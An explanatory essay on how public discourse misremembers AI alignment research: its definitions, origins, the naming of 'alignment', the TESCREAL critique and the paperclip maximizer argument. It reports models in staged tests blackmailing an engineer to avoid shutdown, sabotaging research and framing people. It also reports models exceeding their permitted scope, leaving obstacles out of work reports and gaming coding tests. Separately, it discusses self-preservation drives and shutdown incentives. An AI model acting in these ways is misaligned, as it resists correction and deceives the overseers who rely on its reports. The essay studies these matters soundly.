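# How public discourse misremembers the history and claims of AI alignment research

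## What alignment research is and how to check a claim about it

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems, from today's chatbots to machines that nobody has built yet, pursue what their designers or users intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet "intended behaviour, goals, and values". It adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour, and that other authors define alignment differently.

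The word "intend" reflects a choice about what to align a system with. Someone who instructs an AI assistant to delete all old files probably doesn't intend for it to delete the tax records. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of five things one might align a system with: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) defines an aligned system more narrowly, as one that is trying to do what a human wants. Under that definition, a model that tries to fix a bug and can't is incompetent rather than misaligned. Some authors use "alignment" more broadly, for the whole problem of making advanced AI go well.

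### A current example

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that AI models from across the industry sometimes took drastic actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the attempt to train Claude not to do this. The researchers used three staged tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did these things 22% of the time, averaged over the three tests.

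The team first tried the obvious remedy of showing the model about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant behaving well in very similar situations, but this lowered the rate only to 15%. They then produced new transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values, and the rate fell to about 3%.

A model can learn what a test looks like and little else, so the team tried training material that did not resemble the tests. In this material, a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. Three million tokens of it (tokens are the word fragments that models read) worked as well as about 85 million tokens of imitation tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. In much alignment work, researchers find a failure, change the training, measure again, and then ask what the measurement means. AI now does some of this work. Anthropic's *Automated researchers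 mitigate alignment failures* describes how Claude, working autonomously, trained models to do better on public tests for failures of this general kind.

### Alignment, AI safety and AI ethics

AI safety is the wider effort to prevent harm from AI systems, and alignment is one part of it. The Singapore agenda, for example, also includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, to make it harder to turn a chatbot's harmful advice into a pathogen. Screening is safety work but not alignment, because it doesn't change the chatbot.

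AI ethics concentrates on fairness, accountability and the harm that deployed systems already do. A typical case is a face-recognition system that fails more often on people with darker skin. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) say that safety researchers often trace problems to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace them to social and technical systems that reproduce old inequities on a larger scale.

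The two fields mostly ignore each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, sorted more than 3,500 papers and put 95.4% of them in a category for work that does not seriously engage with the other side. Only 32 papers attacked the other side outright. An AI model did the scoring, and the researchers' own scores matched it only loosely until they had read its reasons, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship across 6,442 papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one field. But the same data could be cited to suggest that the fields overlap, because 51% of researchers with at least two papers count as "mixed", a label that required only one keyword from the other field.

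The word "alignment" itself crosses these borders. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find three rival meanings in the technical literature:

- the system reliably does the tasks people give it;
- its use does not create or worsen harmful social trends;
- it does not work towards undesirable outcomes in the world, above all a takeover by AI.

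If a recommender maximises clicks as its designers wished but gets its users addicted, it is aligned in the task sense and misaligned in the social sense. Making a model more aligned in one sense can also make it less aligned in another. Training a model to make fewer things up reduces misinformation, but someone worried about takeover may think it could also make the model better at scheming.

### Five terms

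In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would either destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A global dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify even if everyone survived it, but a terrible war from which humanity recovers would not.

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Speakers differ on which event and time span they mean, so two people who both say "10%" disagree substantially if one means extinction by 2040 and the other means any permanent loss of humanity's prospects at any time.

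Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", so a program that beats every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else is far from superintelligent.

Alignment failures can be outer or inner misalignment, depending on where they arise. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the distinction.

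Outer misalignment is a gap between the goal that designers specify and the one they intend. For example, they reward a coding model for passing tests, and it learns to recognise the test inputs and return the expected answers without solving the problem. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a training environment built to provoke this, with 103 coding problems whose tests are wrong.

Inner misalignment is a gap between the specified goal and the goal that the trained system ends up with. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze and 0 otherwise. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, and training does not favor either goal. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may competently head for the red objects. Their 2019 definition is narrower than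 today's loose usage. It applies only to a trained system that itself searches among options for those that score well on an internal objective, and Hubinger and colleagues wrote that some systems might do this and others do not.

### How to check a retelling

A retelling distorts a claim when it changes what the claim implies. To check a retelling, a reader needs its exact words, since people misquote retellings too, and the original statement with the sentences around it. The reader can then write down a conclusion that someone would draw from the retelling and ask whether the original supports it. If it does, the difference is harmless. Five kinds of change commonly fail this test.

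In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good wrote that people would never need to invent anything else once they had built an "ultraintelligent" machine, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) quotes the condition, which is easy to cut. Without it, Good's sentence becomes a promise and leaves out the alignment problem.

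A claim can misrepresent a percentage by changing its denominator. Claude Sonnet 4's 22% is a share of staged temptations, but "Claude misbehaves 22% of the time" turns it into a share of everything Claude does. Reassuring numbers are just as easy to misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a test with difficult or impossible tasks and no production safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted scope in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Those results do not support the claim "Astra never oversteps" or the claim "Sol oversteps half the time".

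Some claims attribute one person's view to a whole group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention two stock examples, that people in AI safety are all committed to strong longtermism (roughly, the view that effects on the far future matter most) and that people in AI ethics deny what AI can do. No doubt somebody in each field fits. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) is a subtler and perhaps only borderline case. It describes alignment research as work designed to enact the belief that aligning systems with human values can avert catastrophe. That description fits researchers who fear a takeover, but it fits rather badly someone who trains a model to follow instructions and also calls this alignment.

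People sometimes mistake a thought experiment for a prediction. The best-known example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Burden treats it as an illustration and adds that such apocalyptic outcomes are not guaranteed. "No company would build that" is a decent reply to a forecast, but it hardly applies to an illustration. Someone could make a similar mistake with the red-door maze, a toy example, by citing it as something an AI once did.

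One mistake is to read a later meaning of "AI alignment" into an earlier text. According to Jha and colleagues, the phrase appeared around 2016 among researchers concerned about AI takeover, and others later broadened its meaning. A text from that year that uses the phrase is therefore more likely to be about the danger of takeover than about making chatbots helpful.

### An invented survey

A single sentence can combine several of these changes. Suppose a university team writes to 2,000 AI researchers and 300 reply. The team asks 120 of the 300, chosen at random, how likely superintelligence would be to cause human extinction if someone built it before 2100. All 120 answer, and 48 say 10% or more. A newspaper reports that "40% of AI researchers expect AI to wipe out humanity."

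The 40% figure represents 48 of 120 people, who make up 6% of the researchers the team contacted. Nobody knows what the 1,700 who didn't reply think. Even if the 300 who did reply were perfectly representative of the field, the figure would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

The word "expect" is worse, because a person who answers 10% thinks survival is nine times as likely as extinction. The newspaper's readers will conclude that two in five researchers think extinction is the probable outcome, but the figure of 48 doesn't measure how many think that.

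The condition is also missing. If a respondent answers 10% and gives superintelligence before 2100 an even chance, their probability of extinction by this route is 0.5 × 0.10, or 5%. That is below the threshold that put them among the 48.

A sceptic would make the same mistake in the opposite direction by saying that only 48 of 2,000 researchers, or 2.4%, see a serious danger. That figure counts the 1,700 who didn't reply and the 180 who never saw the question as seeing no serious danger. A fair summary would be: "Of 120 AI researchers who answered, 40% saw at least a one-in-ten chance that superintelligence, if it arrives this century, would end humanity." This leaves out the number of researchers invited and the exact wording of the question, which a careful reader would still want to know, but it doesn't imply anything the survey fails to support.

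### What is not a distortion

People can disagree without misreporting each other. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model, while the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that it "seemed pretty misaligned". Both can be right, since OpenAI compares the model with its own earlier ones, and the most aligned model in a series can still be misaligned. The same is true of deeper disputes. Jha and colleagues quote the AI researcher Yann LeCun's description of takeover fears as "ridiculously overblown". Anyone who repeats that accurately passes the test, whether or not LeCun is correct, because the test covers only how a claim is reported.

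People also change their minds. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. Burden recounts that the institute later moved from trying to build such AI to working on the safety problems it would pose (exactly when is unclear), and that Yudkowsky regards most of his work from before 2002 as obsolete. Quoting a page from 2001 as his present view would be misleading, as would claiming that the institute never wanted to build advanced AI.

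Simplifying a claim is fair if its conclusions still hold where the simplified version is used. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of extinction risks, explains that "existential risk" also covers irrecoverable collapse short of extinction, then uses the two terms interchangeably because extinction is its subject. This does no harm within the review. But if someone's P(doom) also counts permanent dictatorships, reporting it as their probability of extinction misstates what they estimated.

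### Recollections, news reports and surveys

Much of the early discussion of AI risk took place in online communities, so a lot of the field's history comes from participants who post their memories years later. These recollections show what the participants now believe happened, and they are often the quickest way to find a forgotten document. But checking what somebody wrote, and when, requires the original post, and even that is little evidence of how many others agreed at the time.

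A news report is excellent evidence of how a claim was retold, because it records what a newspaper told its readers on a given day. It is only second-hand evidence of the original claim, and the headline may go further than the article. It also doesn't show how many readers believed it. The same page can be an original source for one purpose and a retelling for another. Mowshowitz's post, for example, is the original source for Mowshowitz's opinion of OpenAI's newer models, but it also repeats OpenAI's finding that those models more often left known obstacles out of reports on their work. Anyone who wants to rely on that finding should go to OpenAI's own document.

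Surveys can show how common a belief is, which neither a memory nor an article can do. But they record only how the people who answered responded to one wording at one time. The same people may answer differently if the wording changes, which researchers call a framing effect. A survey of experts about the future measures what they think, and checking whether they are good at forecasting requires comparing their past forecasts with what happened.

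## Where alignment research came from and how it got its name

Alignment research began as a research programme in 2000, long after the first warnings about AI. Popular accounts trace it to science fiction, to one writer and a website, to the publicity of AI companies, or to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Each account is partly true, but their errors mostly come from mistaking a warning for the start of a field. Someone can correctly warn that a capable machine might pursue the wrong purpose, and nobody may act on it for decades. A research programme needs people who work on the problem year after year and build on each other's results.

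### Warnings without a field

*TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, gives a respectable version of the science-fiction origin story. It credits fiction with recognising the danger first, and names Samuel Butler (1863) and Karel Čapek (1920) before any scientist. Čapek belongs there because the robots in his play *R.U.R.*, which brought the word "robot" into English, rebel and drive humanity extinct. Butler fits less well, because *Darwin among the Machines* was a letter to a newspaper. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology of the field, classes it as a publication, not a fictional portrayal.

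Some fiction came close to the modern problem. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots take over large parts of the world to fulfil their Prime Directive, which is to make people happy. This is an example of outer misalignment, a term that appeared some seventy years later. Scientists read such books too. When Alan Turing told an audience in 1951 to expect machines to take control at some stage, he referred them to Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

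So fiction did have an influence, but it doesn't follow that the worry is only a film plot, as people who tell this story often want to conclude. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave an argument that doesn't require the machine to rebel, or to be malicious or conscious. Wiener wrote that people who use "a mechanical agency with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively" had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. If the machine runs too fast for its operators to step in, or they notice a mistake in its purpose too late, the machine carries out the mistake.

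*Safety without alignment* (2023) quotes this sentence from Wiener as an early statement of the basic assumption behind alignment. The paper argues against alignment as a route to safety, so its authors had no reason to give the field a distinguished ancestor. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a more dramatic line from the same essay, about the catastrophe of "the dominance of the machine", and interprets it as machines questioning human control and seeking to reverse it. Someone who knows only that line could easily group Wiener with Čapek.

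I. J. Good added the idea of runaway improvement. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. That includes designing machines, so it could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". (Good wrote the paper in 1965 and published it in 1966, so citations give both years.) *TASRA* credits Good with highlighting the threat of losing control. This is a bit generous, because the danger appears in Good's argument only in the condition that the machine be docile. Burden says only that the sentence stating this condition hints at the danger.

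Others followed at long intervals. In a 1979 interview for Pamela McCorduck's book *Machines Who Think*, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin described how hard it would be to control machines smarter than people. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that a "singularity", a point at which machines surpass human understanding, could end in human extinction if nobody could prevent or confine it. Even the astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote a book about catastrophic risks, placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at the edge of "the visionary fringe", or beyond it.

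The people who wrote about AI safety before 2000 had other jobs. *Timeline of AI safety* lists books, essays, films and novels from those years, but no organisation devoted to the problem.

### The institute that set out to build superintelligence

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the first organisation in the chronology, on 27 July 2000. Many accounts, including Burden's, name only Yudkowsky as founder. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Burden dates the new name to 2012, while *Timeline of AI safety* puts it in the period from 2013.

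From 2000 to 2006, the institute stated its purpose on its tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It changed the wording in 2007, so the forms show when its official aim changed, which Burden could not date exactly.

The institute already recognized the danger in 2000. Yudkowsky expected the first AI that could rewrite itself to gain, at least potentially, almost absolute physical power, and asked what a friendly one would do with it. In 2001 the institute defined Friendly AI as the study of how to get AI systems that make real-world plans to act in ways that benefit people and don't harm them. Yudkowsky then proposed a goal for such a system, "coherent extrapolated volition". Roughly, the system would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, but only where those wishes agree. Burden asks how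 much agreement would be enough, which Yudkowsky's proposal leaves open.

Roytburg and Miller come close to crediting the field to one writer when they say that the AI safety paradigm "originates with philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky". This is roughly right about the continuous research programme, which was mostly the work of a handful of people from 2000 until about 2012, with those two the most prominent. But Wiener had published the idea itself four decades earlier. In 2013, Jonah Sinick pointed out the resemblance between Wiener's article and Yudkowsky's thinking, though this doesn't show that Yudkowsky got the idea from Wiener.

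Yudkowsky founded LessWrong later still, in 2009, as a forum on reasoning, and it became a meeting place for people worried about AI. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of how the field formed, treats online forums as one channel among several, alongside career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

Even in the early years, some of the important work came from elsewhere. Bill Hibbard published *Super-Intelligent Machines* in 2002. The legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the risk at length in 2004, and MIRI later judged that he had apparently arrived at it independently of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with quite different goals would tend to develop the same "drives", including self-preservation, acquiring resources and resisting changes to their goals. Self-preservation, for example, would help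 a system achieve its goal, whatever the goal is, because a system that no longer exists can't achieve it. Bostrom, who had published the paperclip example in 2003 and founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, developed Omohundro's point into the thesis of instrumental convergence.

By then people were building on each other's work, as they had not done with the earlier warnings. Nate Soares of MIRI and colleagues, for instance, asked whether designers could remove the drive for self-preservation by adjusting how much a machine values being switched off. If the value is too low, the machine resists. If it is too high, the machine has a reason to behave so badly that its overseers switch it off. Setting the values of shutdown and continued operation exactly equal doesn't help much either, since a machine that is indifferent to shutdown has an incentive to take large risks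 and then force a shutdown unless things go very well. This is a well-defined problem even for people who don't believe superintelligence is imminent.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought these ideas together in 2014 and reached a much wider audience. Burden thinks its publicity may have contributed to the growth in research and funding that followed. But deep learning was also growing rapidly at the time, so it is hard to tell how much the book contributed.

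### Machine learning, the companies and ChatGPT

In 2016 a group of machine-learning researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Roytburg and Miller credit it with turning the philosophers' worries into a technical agenda. It named five problems:

- side effects, such as a robot knocking over a vase because nobody told it not to;
- reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted;
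- scalable oversight, or supervising work that is too extensive or expensive for people to check in full;
- safe exploration, or trying new actions without doing anything disastrous;
- distributional shift, when a system meets conditions unlike those it trained on.

A graduate student could test ideas about any of these on an ordinary computer.

Learning from human feedback came out of this period. People compare several answers from a model and mark which they prefer. Researchers train a second model to predict those preferences, then train the first to produce answers that the second scores highly. In March 2023, *Safety without alignment* called alignment the dominant approach to AI safety and cited this method, as OpenAI practised it, as the main example. OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT. Alignment research therefore helped to produce ChatGPT, and the idea that it began afterwards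 gets the order at least partly backwards.

The story that alignment research began after ChatGPT turns up in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, a 2023 article in which the philosopher Émile P. Torres refers to the "recent emergence" of AI doomerism, led by Yudkowsky. Torres uses the phrase in passing, and the same article traces the ideas behind doomerism to the late 1980s, but a reader who remembers only the phrase would get the date wrong by more than twenty years. In February 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, *AI Development for the Public Interest* described AI safety as a young research community that had no conference of its own but regularly held workshops at the big machine-learning conferences.

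The story is much more accurate if "began" means "became large". *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers made up 0.5% of the total in 2020 and 6.4% in 2025. The conferences nearly tripled in size over those years, so the number of safety papers grew even faster than their share, from about 35 to 1,290. Almost three in five of the 2,182 safety papers in the six-year sample appeared in 2025. Much of the field's early work appeared in institute reports and on web forums, so conference papers are a poor guide to that period, but they leave little doubt that most of the field's conference literature is very new.

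The claim that AI companies invented alignment as publicity is harder to find in print. The closest argument comes from Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. As Jaiswal (2025) summarises it in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, companies that frame the attempt to build highly general AI as a safety issue can call themselves safety organisations while they make unsafe products and gather power. Jaiswal's heading, "Co-opting safety", rightly implies that AI safety existed before the companies made use of it. The Singularity Institute was ten years old when DeepMind started, 15 when OpenAI did and about 20 when former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic.

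Some of the influence went from people worried about AI to the companies building it. Jaan Tallinn, an early funder of AI safety, was also an early investor in DeepMind. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, granted OpenAI $30 million and MIRI $3.75 million. This history doesn't show that the companies are sincere when they talk about safety today, so it doesn't answer the charge that they talk about catastrophe to win regulations that suit them.

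The question of who started alignment research has several correct answers. Wiener stated the problem in 1960, the Singularity Institute began continuous work on it in 2000, and in 2016 *Concrete Problems* helped make it an ordinary subject within machine learning, but none of them named the field.

### How "alignment" replaced "Friendly AI"

MIRI called its subject Friendly AI for most of its first 14 years. People there recall that by 2014 they wanted a new name, and so did Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Neither they nor Russell liked Bostrom's term, "the control problem". Russell suggested "the alignment problem" in conversation, people at MIRI liked it, and they and Russell started using it in public.

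Other recollections differ. In one reconstruction, the phrase started with an essay Russell published in November 2014, Rob Bensinger of MIRI picked it up from there, Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015, and the researcher Paul Christiano used it in 2016. When asked at a public event, Russell said he had not coined the name.

The essay is Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, a contribution to a discussion on the website Edge. Its title alludes to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of power from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933. The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. "Value alignment" was already in the literature by then, in a 2002 conference paper by Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter that hardly anyone cited. The wordings, in order of date, were:

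| Date | Text | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Shapiro and Shachter's paper | "value alignment" |
| 23 October 2014 | MIRI's draft research agenda | "Friendly AI" |
| 14 November 2014 | Russell's essay | "provably aligned with human values" |
| By 20 November 2014 | MIRI's later draft | "aligned AI" |
| December 2014 | MIRI's published agenda | "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned" |
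| July 2016 | MIRI's second agenda | "aligned with the interests of the operators" |

The dates of the two drafts come from someone on MIRI's side who looked them up later. If they are right, MIRI changed its vocabulary in the same four weeks that Russell's essay appeared. The timing fits equally well whether Russell suggested the change privately or somebody at MIRI read the essay. A private conversation would have left no dated text, so we can't tell from the documents which explanation is right.

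MIRI can't have waited until 2015 to adopt the term, although Yudkowsky personally may have. Jha and colleagues date the phrase to about 2016, which is some two years too late for the vocabulary but may be a fair date for its wider use. Russell's denial needn't contradict MIRI's memory, because he could have suggested the word without having invented it. Even before the switch, MIRI's drafts had described systems as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers", so the ordinary English word was in use before it became a name.

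It is easy to misquote the agenda by using the 2017 text as evidence of what MIRI wrote in 2014. The 2014 version was titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, and MIRI replaced it in 2017 with a rewrite under a new title. One person looking for the first use of the term wrongly concluded that the original had vanished from the internet. MIRI later put up a page of superseded versions.

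Russell and MIRI meant different things by "alignment". For Russell, as people at MIRI understood it, alignment meant giving an AI good goals, in particular goals that defer to people. MIRI wanted good results from powerful AI by any technical means, including limiting what a system can do and confining it. If engineers couldn't give a powerful system good goals, but could confine it so securely that it could only answer questions about chemistry, and the answers were safe to use, they would have made progress on MIRI's problem but not on Russell's. MIRI chose "AI alignment" over Russell's "value alignment" partly because it didn't want people to think that teaching a machine human values was the whole job.

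Russell's version was also broader, because it covered less intelligent systems. In an undated set of slides headed "Value alignment", Russell wrote that people need it "even for subintelligent systems in human environments". Elsewhere on Edge, Russell described a household robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning and learns that coffee is sometimes desirable. The robot learns what to do for someone who wants coffee, without coming to want it itself. So the claim that "alignment" originally meant preventing an AI takeover, and that companies later stretched it to cover helpful assistants, is only partly right, since it describes MIRI's usage much better than Russell's.

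MIRI also changed what it meant by "alignment", from "beneficial goals" in 2014 to the interests of the operators in 2016. Its researchers began to illustrate the problem with a deliberately unphilosophical task, getting an AI to make two strawberries that are identical down to the cells, without anything strange or disruptive happening along the way. Christiano meanwhile used "intent alignment" for something narrower, an AI that tries to do what its user wants. Much of this history comes from an account that Soares skimmed and said didn't quite match what he remembered. The account is probably reliable about the existence of the split, but less so about anyone's reasons.

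Russell and MIRI had begun exchanging ideas earlier. A commenter in *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem*, a LessWrong thread about the new name, noted that Russell's 2009 textbook already mentions Yudkowsky and Omohundro. The thread also contains the persistent objection that people's values are not provably aligned with each other's, so it is unclear what a machine should be aligned with.

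Russell later preferred other terms, such as "provably beneficial AI" and finally "the problem of control", which resembles the Bostrom phrase that both sides had disliked in 2014. The term "alignment" spread without him. A newsletter took the name in April 2018, and a research forum did the same in July. Wikipedia's editors adopted it in April 2020, and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* came out six months later.

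### The TESCREAL genealogy

Gebru and Torres offer a quite different history. Their 2024 paper on the "TESCREAL bundle" takes its acronym from seven movements and beliefs:

- transhumanism, which wants to use technology to take people far beyond their present abilities;
- Extropianism and cosmism, two close relatives that look forward to space settlement and "posthuman" minds;
- singularitarianism, the expectation that people will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon;
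- Rationalism, the community around Yudkowsky that tries to improve how people reason;
- effective altruism, which tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible;
- longtermism.

Jaiswal says that Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on money and connections, and histories of eugenics. They argue that transhumanism came out of twentieth-century eugenics, that the other six ideologies in the bundle are closely tied to transhumanism and share many of its members, and that eugenic attitudes survive in the bundle, above all in a preoccupation with IQ. They also find a shared expectation that technology will bring either utopia or apocalypse.

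Their subject is the race to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, presents the paper as an answer to how AGI became a dominant goal. Globaia, which published simplified definitions based on the paper, also says the claim is about the ideologies behind this race. Silva instead reports it as a claim about the ancestry of "the AI safety movement". That reading has some basis, because the paper also covers people who warn of an AI apocalypse, and Torres wrote in Truthdig that longtermists "pioneered" AI safety. But a finding about why people want to build AGI does not automatically explain why others want to make it safe or stop it.

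Much of the genealogy is accurate as a history of influence. *Timeline of AI safety*, whose compilers show no hostility to the field, describes AI safety between 2000 and 2012 as closely tied to transhumanism. The institute's original aim was to create the superintelligence that transhumanists hoped for. Torres also points to a passage in which Bostrom lists, among the existential risks, the possibility that less intellectually talented people have more children, until "we might evolve into a less brainy but more fertile species". Bostrom sent a racist email to the Extropians' mailing list, and later apologised for the slur in it but, according to Torres, not for its claim about race and intelligence. Bostrom's own writing documents his part in these links, so nobody has to infer it from a hidden network.

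The influence covers only part of the history. Torres dates the start of the bundle to the late 1980s, over 25 years after Wiener's argument, and *Timeline of AI safety* describes the years from 2013 to 2022 as a separation from transhumanism. The causal claim about companies is even harder to check. Torres grants in Truthdig that Microsoft and Google want profit, but calls the bundle "no less integral". In *TESCREAL*, a later reference article, Torres writes that the AGI race emerged to fulfil the "cosmic mission of realizing utopia". Quotations from founders can show that some of them believed in such a mission, but not that the companies would have acted differently without it.

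Torres's Truthdig article also changes its definition of "TESCREAList." At first the term means someone who endorses most or all of the bundle. Later it means anyone "linked to more than one" of the seven ideologies, which could include an effective altruist who reads LessWrong and has no wish to live forever. The article also describes existential risk as any event that would prevent a posthuman utopia full of happy digital people. But by Bostrom's own definition, a nuclear war that killed everyone would count, even for someone who finds the idea of digital people absurd.

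The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, concedes that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who agree on voting and free speech without noticing. Brennan's objection is that the label treats the premises of a conversation as the beliefs of everyone in it. Many effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in transhumanism. The objection applies more to Torres's journalism than to the 2024 paper, because the paper, as Jaiswal reports, acknowledges that not everyone who works towards AGI holds these views.

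Brennan also argues that the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone within 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". This is right when the probability is high. Someone who puts the risk at 20% doesn't need a theory about the far future, because the deaths of eight billion people are reason enough to worry. If the risk is one in ten thousand, the philosophy does matter. Torres cites Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold at least 10^58 digital people. Anyone who counts all of them will find even a tiny risk more urgent than present poverty, while many others will not. A critic of longtermism can therefore have a good argument about priorities without having any argument that the risk doesn't exist.

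The history of an idea is also weak evidence about whether it is true. Good's argument has one premise about what an ultraintelligent machine could do and another about what designing machines involves, and a reader can dispute either without knowing what Good believed about eugenics. An idea's history matters more when people rely on authority. If most people who think a catastrophe is likely came to the subject through one community and learned its assumptions, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who reached it separately, which is a reason to examine their arguments more closely.

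Supporters can make the same kind of argument about their critics. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics' language about secular religion to theological and ideological debates of the early and middle twentieth century. Even if this history is entirely correct, Gebru and Torres could still be right about who influenced whom.

The complaint that safety research neglects racism also doesn't depend on the field's genealogy. Of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's study, 8 mention race. Silva attributes such neglect to the field's intellectual roots, but part of the gap comes from how the papers were sorted. Each paper got one main label, and the definition of "AI ethics" included discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial harm would almost always have been labeled AI ethics rather than safety. Sorting doesn't explain the gap in company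 policy. Silva found that most of the frameworks AI developers use to define when a model is too dangerous have no trigger for discriminatory harm, and names NVIDIA and Cohere as the exceptions.

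## What the paperclip maximizer argument claims and who first made it

The paperclip maximizer first appeared in print in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), which uses it twice. The first use illustrates that an artificial mind needn't share human motives. A superintelligence could have a goal that is "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and would resist any attempt to change it. In the second, a superintelligence's well-meaning programmers "make a big mistake in designing its goal system", and it turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

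Those few sentences are hardly an argument by themselves. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, supplied most of the reasoning nine years later. The full argument has four premises:

- Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
- Agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources and their own survival (instrumental convergence).
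- For some goals, the best possible outcome leaves no room for people.
- A superintelligence could become powerful enough to bring that outcome about.

It follows that a superintelligence could destroy humanity without hating anyone, and that it would do so if it had such a goal and enough power. The argument describes what is possible and what would follow, without giving a date or probability. LessWrong's old wiki entry, *Paperclip maximizer*, explains that paperclips make a good example partly because the goal is "very unlikely to be implemented". A forecast would also need a premise about how likely developers are to accidentally give a powerful system a goal of this kind.

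Bostrom himself concludes, just as modestly, that "we cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share the values people associate with wisdom, or that one with a harmless-sounding goal will leave people alone.

### Intelligence and goals

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Bostrom defines intelligence, for this purpose, as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. The orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence could in principle" go with more or less any final goal. In one of Bostrom's examples, a machine could be superb at planning and have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay.

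The "more or less" covers odd cases. A very simple system might not have the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The words "in principle" matter more. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis is about logical possibility and doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal, whether that goal is arbitrary or respects people. John Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) stresses the same point about Bostrom's book, where Bostrom supposes only that a superintelligence "could be" programmed with stable and overwhelming goals.

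Reporting the thesis as "clever machines will have random goals" therefore distorts it. Elsewhere in the 2012 paper, Bostrom does say that a goal like counting sand would be easier to build in than humanlike values, but that is a separate claim about engineering, and a reader can reject it and still accept the thesis. The claim is also less obvious than it used to be, because nobody writes goals into large language models by hand. Developers would have to find out how to train a model to have only the goal of counting sand, just as they would for humanlike values.

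The main objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would work out what is right and then want to do it. Yudkowsky once believed something close to this. Bostrom had written to him that some very intelligent people are wicked, and that recognising what is good is different from being motivated to do it. In a December 1998 reply, Yudkowsky hoped that even a badly built superintelligence would turn out moral, and wrote that making sure such minds would be kind to humans "would be immoral." He later called his early view a mistake and became one of the thesis's best-known defenders.

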